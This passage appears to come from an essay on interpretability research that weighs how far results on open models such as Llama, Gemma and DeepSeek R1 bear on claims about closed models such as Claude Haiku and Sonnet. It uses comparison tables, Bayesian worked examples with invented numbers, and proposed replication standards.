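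Anthropic's experiments on Haiku don't distinguish these possibilities either. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which confirms that Haiku handles the last digit separately from the rough size, but the Clock algorithm also separates them, using circles with different periods. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, and note that some of the features they found, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit the circle description.

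The evidence for separate paths in Haiku is therefore good, but the claim about a memorised table is less certain, because the transcoder may have partly created the table. Haiku could also differ from the three open models. Researchers could test for a transcoder effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which has the helix and for which *Llama Scope* provides transcoders at every layer. If Llama's graphs also consist of lookup features, then finding such features in Haiku is not evidence against a helix.

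## What an open result says about a closed model

Searching for lookup features in Llama would change how far to trust a claim about Haiku, even though it wouldn't test Haiku itself. Almost all the open evidence about closed-model reports is indirect in this way. How much weight it deserves depends on how the open test differs from the original, and on whether the claim is about a method, language models in general, or one particular model.

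Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats generalizing from one model to others as a sampling problem. Psychologists who want to learn about people in general try to test a representative group, but interpretability researchers test the models they can get. Developers released those models for their own commercial or research reasons, so it is unclear what wider population they represent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also lists as an open question whether conclusions carry over from one model family to another.

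### How an open test differs from the original

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the distinction between results reproducibility, where reimplementing a method gives statistically similar values, and inferential reproducibility, where different set-ups lead to similar conclusions. Outsiders can check only inferential reproducibility for Sonnet, Haiku and GPT-4.

An open test can therefore fail although the claim about the closed model is true, or succeed although it is false. Each of the usual differences can cause either error:

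| Difference | Possible false failure | Possible false success |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | The open model is too weak at the task to have the mechanism | The small model uses a simple method that the larger one has replaced |
| Training data | The open model saw little text about the concept | The open model's text favours the effect, as balanced multilingual text might favour shared concepts |
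| Chat tuning | A base model lacks a concept that fine-tuning added | A base model's latent for flattery in stories passes for an assistant's tendency to flatter users |
| Dictionary width | The concept is too rare to get a latent | A narrow dictionary has one general latent that a wider one would have split |
| Layer | The concept forms later in the model, or has already served its purpose | Researchers search many layers and report the best match |
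| Training method | The method suppresses the effect | The method creates the effect in any model |
| Selection of examples | Typical latents do worse than the ones a company chose to present | Researchers pick the open latents that fit |

Newer dictionaries don't necessarily reduce these differences. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen models, but six of them are base models, and its widest dictionary has about 128,000 latents. Anthropic's widest dictionary for Sonnet has 256 times as many.

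Gemma Scope 2's training also differs from Anthropic's in ways that affect particular claims. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training, which helps preserve general latents, so tests on these dictionaries could find less splitting or absorption than Anthropic's method would have produced in the same model. They made the chat-model dictionaries by further training the base-model dictionaries on Gemma's own responses to users' prompts. This makes the two sets easy to compare, but a dictionary that starts with the base model's concepts may be slower to learn new ones.

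Two reasonable analyses can disagree even about the same model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale ran one software library with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. About half of the combinations produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers performed the task and how many components were involved.

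Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The statements most often credited the early layers (41% of analyses), followed by the late layers (28%). Using the same evaluation metric throughout reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but only to 59%. Among circuits of equal size, analyses disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

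A team that analysed an open model with different settings could therefore contradict Anthropic even if the two models were identical. The 73% isn't an estimate for attribution graphs, though, because Mahale's circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLPs, not dictionary latents, and the study covers one small model and one task.

### Claims about a method, about models in general and about one model

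The claim that dictionaries split features as they grow is about a training method, so it can be tested nearly as well on an open model as on a closed one. The evidence is especially strong when a result holds in several models and has a mathematical explanation, as splitting does.

"Language models share concepts between languages" is a claim about models in general. Each open model adds one case, and the cases are more convincing if the models differ in size, architecture and training data. But a general claim can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Trott lists five ways in which parts of two models could correspond:

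- they do the same thing;
- they are at a similar depth;
- they form at a similar point in training;
- they connect to other parts in similar ways;
- they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott looked at attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine versions of each of four Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters). The versions of each model differed only in their random seeds. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every case. Their growth over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location was much less consistent, and they appeared in different layers even across versions of the smallest model. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

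Open models also prepare for a rhyme before they reach it, but only two of those tested clearly use the newline, where Haiku's planned words were active. A test that looked only at the newline would have missed planning in most of these models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) recommends looking for what stays constant across seeds, model sizes and training, and restating the explanation at that level if necessary. For example, individual latents may change between runs while the subspace they span stays the same.

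Open models provide very little evidence about a claim such as "This latent in Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge," because the latent's meaning depends on what it responds to and what it does in Sonnet. A coffee latent in Llama shows only that such latents exist, and the lack of a bridge latent in Gemma would not count against the claim. Open results affect a claim like this only through the methods behind it. For instance, if automatic labels often turn out to be wrong in Llama, there is more reason to doubt any label that Anthropic produced in the same way and did not check.

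In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) report a pilot study that classified 186 claims from 50 papers. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence, given how readers usually understand verbs such as "encodes". Steering, for example, shows that adding a direction changes the output. Researchers often report this as showing that the model represents the concept, but the direction might mix several concepts or act through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. If steering also works in Llama, that is further evidence that adding a direction changes the output, but it still doesn't show that the model represents the concept.

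### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to calculate how much an open result should change a person's mind. The numbers here are invented. Suppose someone gives a claim about Haiku a probability of 0.7. They think an open test would succeed with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The second number isn't zero because the open model could have a mechanism that Haiku lacks, or the researchers could have chosen favourable examples. After a success, the probability that the claim is true is

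$$\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.4}=\frac{0.56}{0.68}\approx0.82$$

and after a failure it is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.2}{0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.6}=\frac{0.14}{0.32}\approx0.44$$

A failed replication has the larger effect here because it is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true (0.6 compared with 0.2), while a successful one is only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

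Now suppose the open model is much smaller and would show the effect half as often in either case:

| Open test | Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance of success if it is false | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of similar size | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Much smaller model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Test that almost anything passes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

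With the smaller model, a success raises the probability as much as before, but a failure lowers it only from 0.7 to 0.64. The failure to find rhyme planning in Gemma 2 2B, which was based on a single poem, is roughly this weak as evidence. The last row describes a test that can't distinguish true claims from false ones. Average interpretability scores are close to such a test when the claim is that a dictionary found something the model learned, because dictionaries for random networks can score just as well.

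Repeated successes count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Three independent successes with the first row's numbers would raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.95. But many open studies use the same Gemma Scope dictionaries, which all started from one random seed. If a quirk of those dictionaries caused the first success, it could cause the next two as well.

### Why a flaw in a shared method carries over

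When an open model lacks a phenomenon that a company reported, any of the differences in the first table could be the reason. A flaw in a method that both studies used is harder to dismiss, because it also affects the company's own evidence.

In another invented example, a claim starts at even odds. A company then makes an observation that has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and apparently only 0.1 if it is false, which raises the claim's probability to 0.9. Open research later shows that the method would produce the same observation 60% of the time even if the claim were false. The claim's probability falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6, without any new experiment on the company's model.

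This reasoning requires evidence that the flaw comes from the method rather than from the open model or one badly trained dictionary. That evidence is strong for the crosscoder artefact, since the cause is visible in the loss function and a different sparsity method largely removed it. It is also fairly strong for shattered geometry, because the argument that a single transcoder feature can't detect a sum in one step rests on arithmetic and so applies to Haiku as much as to Llama.

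The poor reconstructions from the Llama Scope dictionaries are no evidence about the quality of Anthropic's dictionaries. The low steering scores in *AxBench* are limited evidence, because poor labels and a different clamping formula may explain part of them.

A flaw found in an open model can also be present in a closed one, but to a different degree. For example, the share of latents wrongly classified as exclusive to one model in Gemma's crosscoder can't be used to estimate the share in Sonnet's. A claim about a closed model can also still be true after an open result has weakened some of the evidence for it.

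### Whether open models are good enough stand-ins

Ronge and colleagues defend the use of stand-ins most explicitly. They assume weak universality, the idea that models with similar tasks, data and architectures converge on similar features. On that assumption, they consider their Llama results "indicative, if not representative" of Anthropic's work. They also argue that companies have a greater duty to report fully and honestly when nobody else can audit their models. If outsiders easily find mislabelled latents in Llama, it is reasonable to ask Anthropic how common they are in Sonnet.

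The version of weak universality that Lan and colleagues use would support comparing what two models can do, but not comparing their individual latents. The evidence for a stronger version is mixed, because latents that respond to the same text in two models can still affect the models' outputs differently.

There is also a practical argument for using open models as stand-ins. Trott quotes a 2020 essay on image models in which Chris Olah and colleagues write that if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. This is a good reason to want universality to be true, but it isn't evidence for it.

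The opposing view is that claims about large models need tests on large models. In the joint report on attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues say that extending the work to larger models is unfinished. In the rhyme experiments, for example, researchers who had stopped at Gemma 3 12B would have reported a clear failure at the newline and missed the effect in the 27B version.

An open model needs to match the closed model in more than size. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes steering DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Steering from the first token of the response, Goodfire's usual method, failed. Steering worked only when it began after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". With some latents, such as one for answering quickly, too much steering made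 the model return to its normal behaviour before it became incoherent.

Goodfire had not seen either effect in models without this kind of reasoning, and suspects that R1's training is responsible. These are early observations without success rates. Still, anyone who copied the usual steering procedure exactly could have concluded that R1's latents can't be used to steer it.

Open models are good enough for testing methods. For a claim that depends on scale, such as Anthropic's report that larger models share more features between languages, a series of sizes from one family is much more useful than a single model. If an effect grows steadily from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, it is reasonable to expect it in Sonnet. If it appears only in the largest model, its absence from the smaller ones is weak evidence that Sonnet lacks it.

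### The largest open models with dictionaries

R1 appears to be the largest open model with public dictionaries. Goodfire released two, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. In the model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, Goodfire acknowledges that most independent researchers would struggle to run the model, so the release includes the passages on which each latent fires most strongly. Researchers without the hardware can therefore read examples but not test their own prompts, much as with GPT-4.

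Goodfire has since trained a dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that the company recorded activations for 3 billion tokens in a single night, which would have taken about a year at 100 tokens per second. The activations for one layer took up about 33 terabytes, even after compression. Three billion tokens is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary. The post doesn't announce a public release of the Kimi dictionary.

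For outsiders, the main obstacle to testing at scale is now the computing power needed to run very large models and train wide dictionaries for them, rather than a lack of open weights. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

### Standards for replication

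Interpretability researchers have no agreed rule for how closely an open model must match a closed one, but several recent papers propose standards that would help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to the reforms that psychology adopted after many of its findings failed to replicate. These include publishing the analysis plan in advance, using larger samples and correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. An advance plan would be particularly useful here because it commits researchers to a definition of failure before they know which latents work.

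*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks every paper that makes a causal claim to list the assumptions behind it, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if they were wrong. For an open replication, one of those assumptions is that the open and closed models are alike in the relevant respect. Joshi and colleagues point out that causal inference already has a theory, called transportability, of when a result from one setting applies in another.

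Mahale proposes that, for evidence companies submit to regulators, at least a set share of all defensible analyses should reach the same conclusion. The most lenient version sets this share at 80%, but for the GPT-2 circuits the most common conclusion reached 41%. Applying this rule to an open replication would show whether a failure depends on one team's settings.

Anthropic and OpenAI could remove most of the differences without releasing any weights. An outside group could write a test, publish the plan and run the test on open models. Either company could then run the same code on its own model and publish the result.
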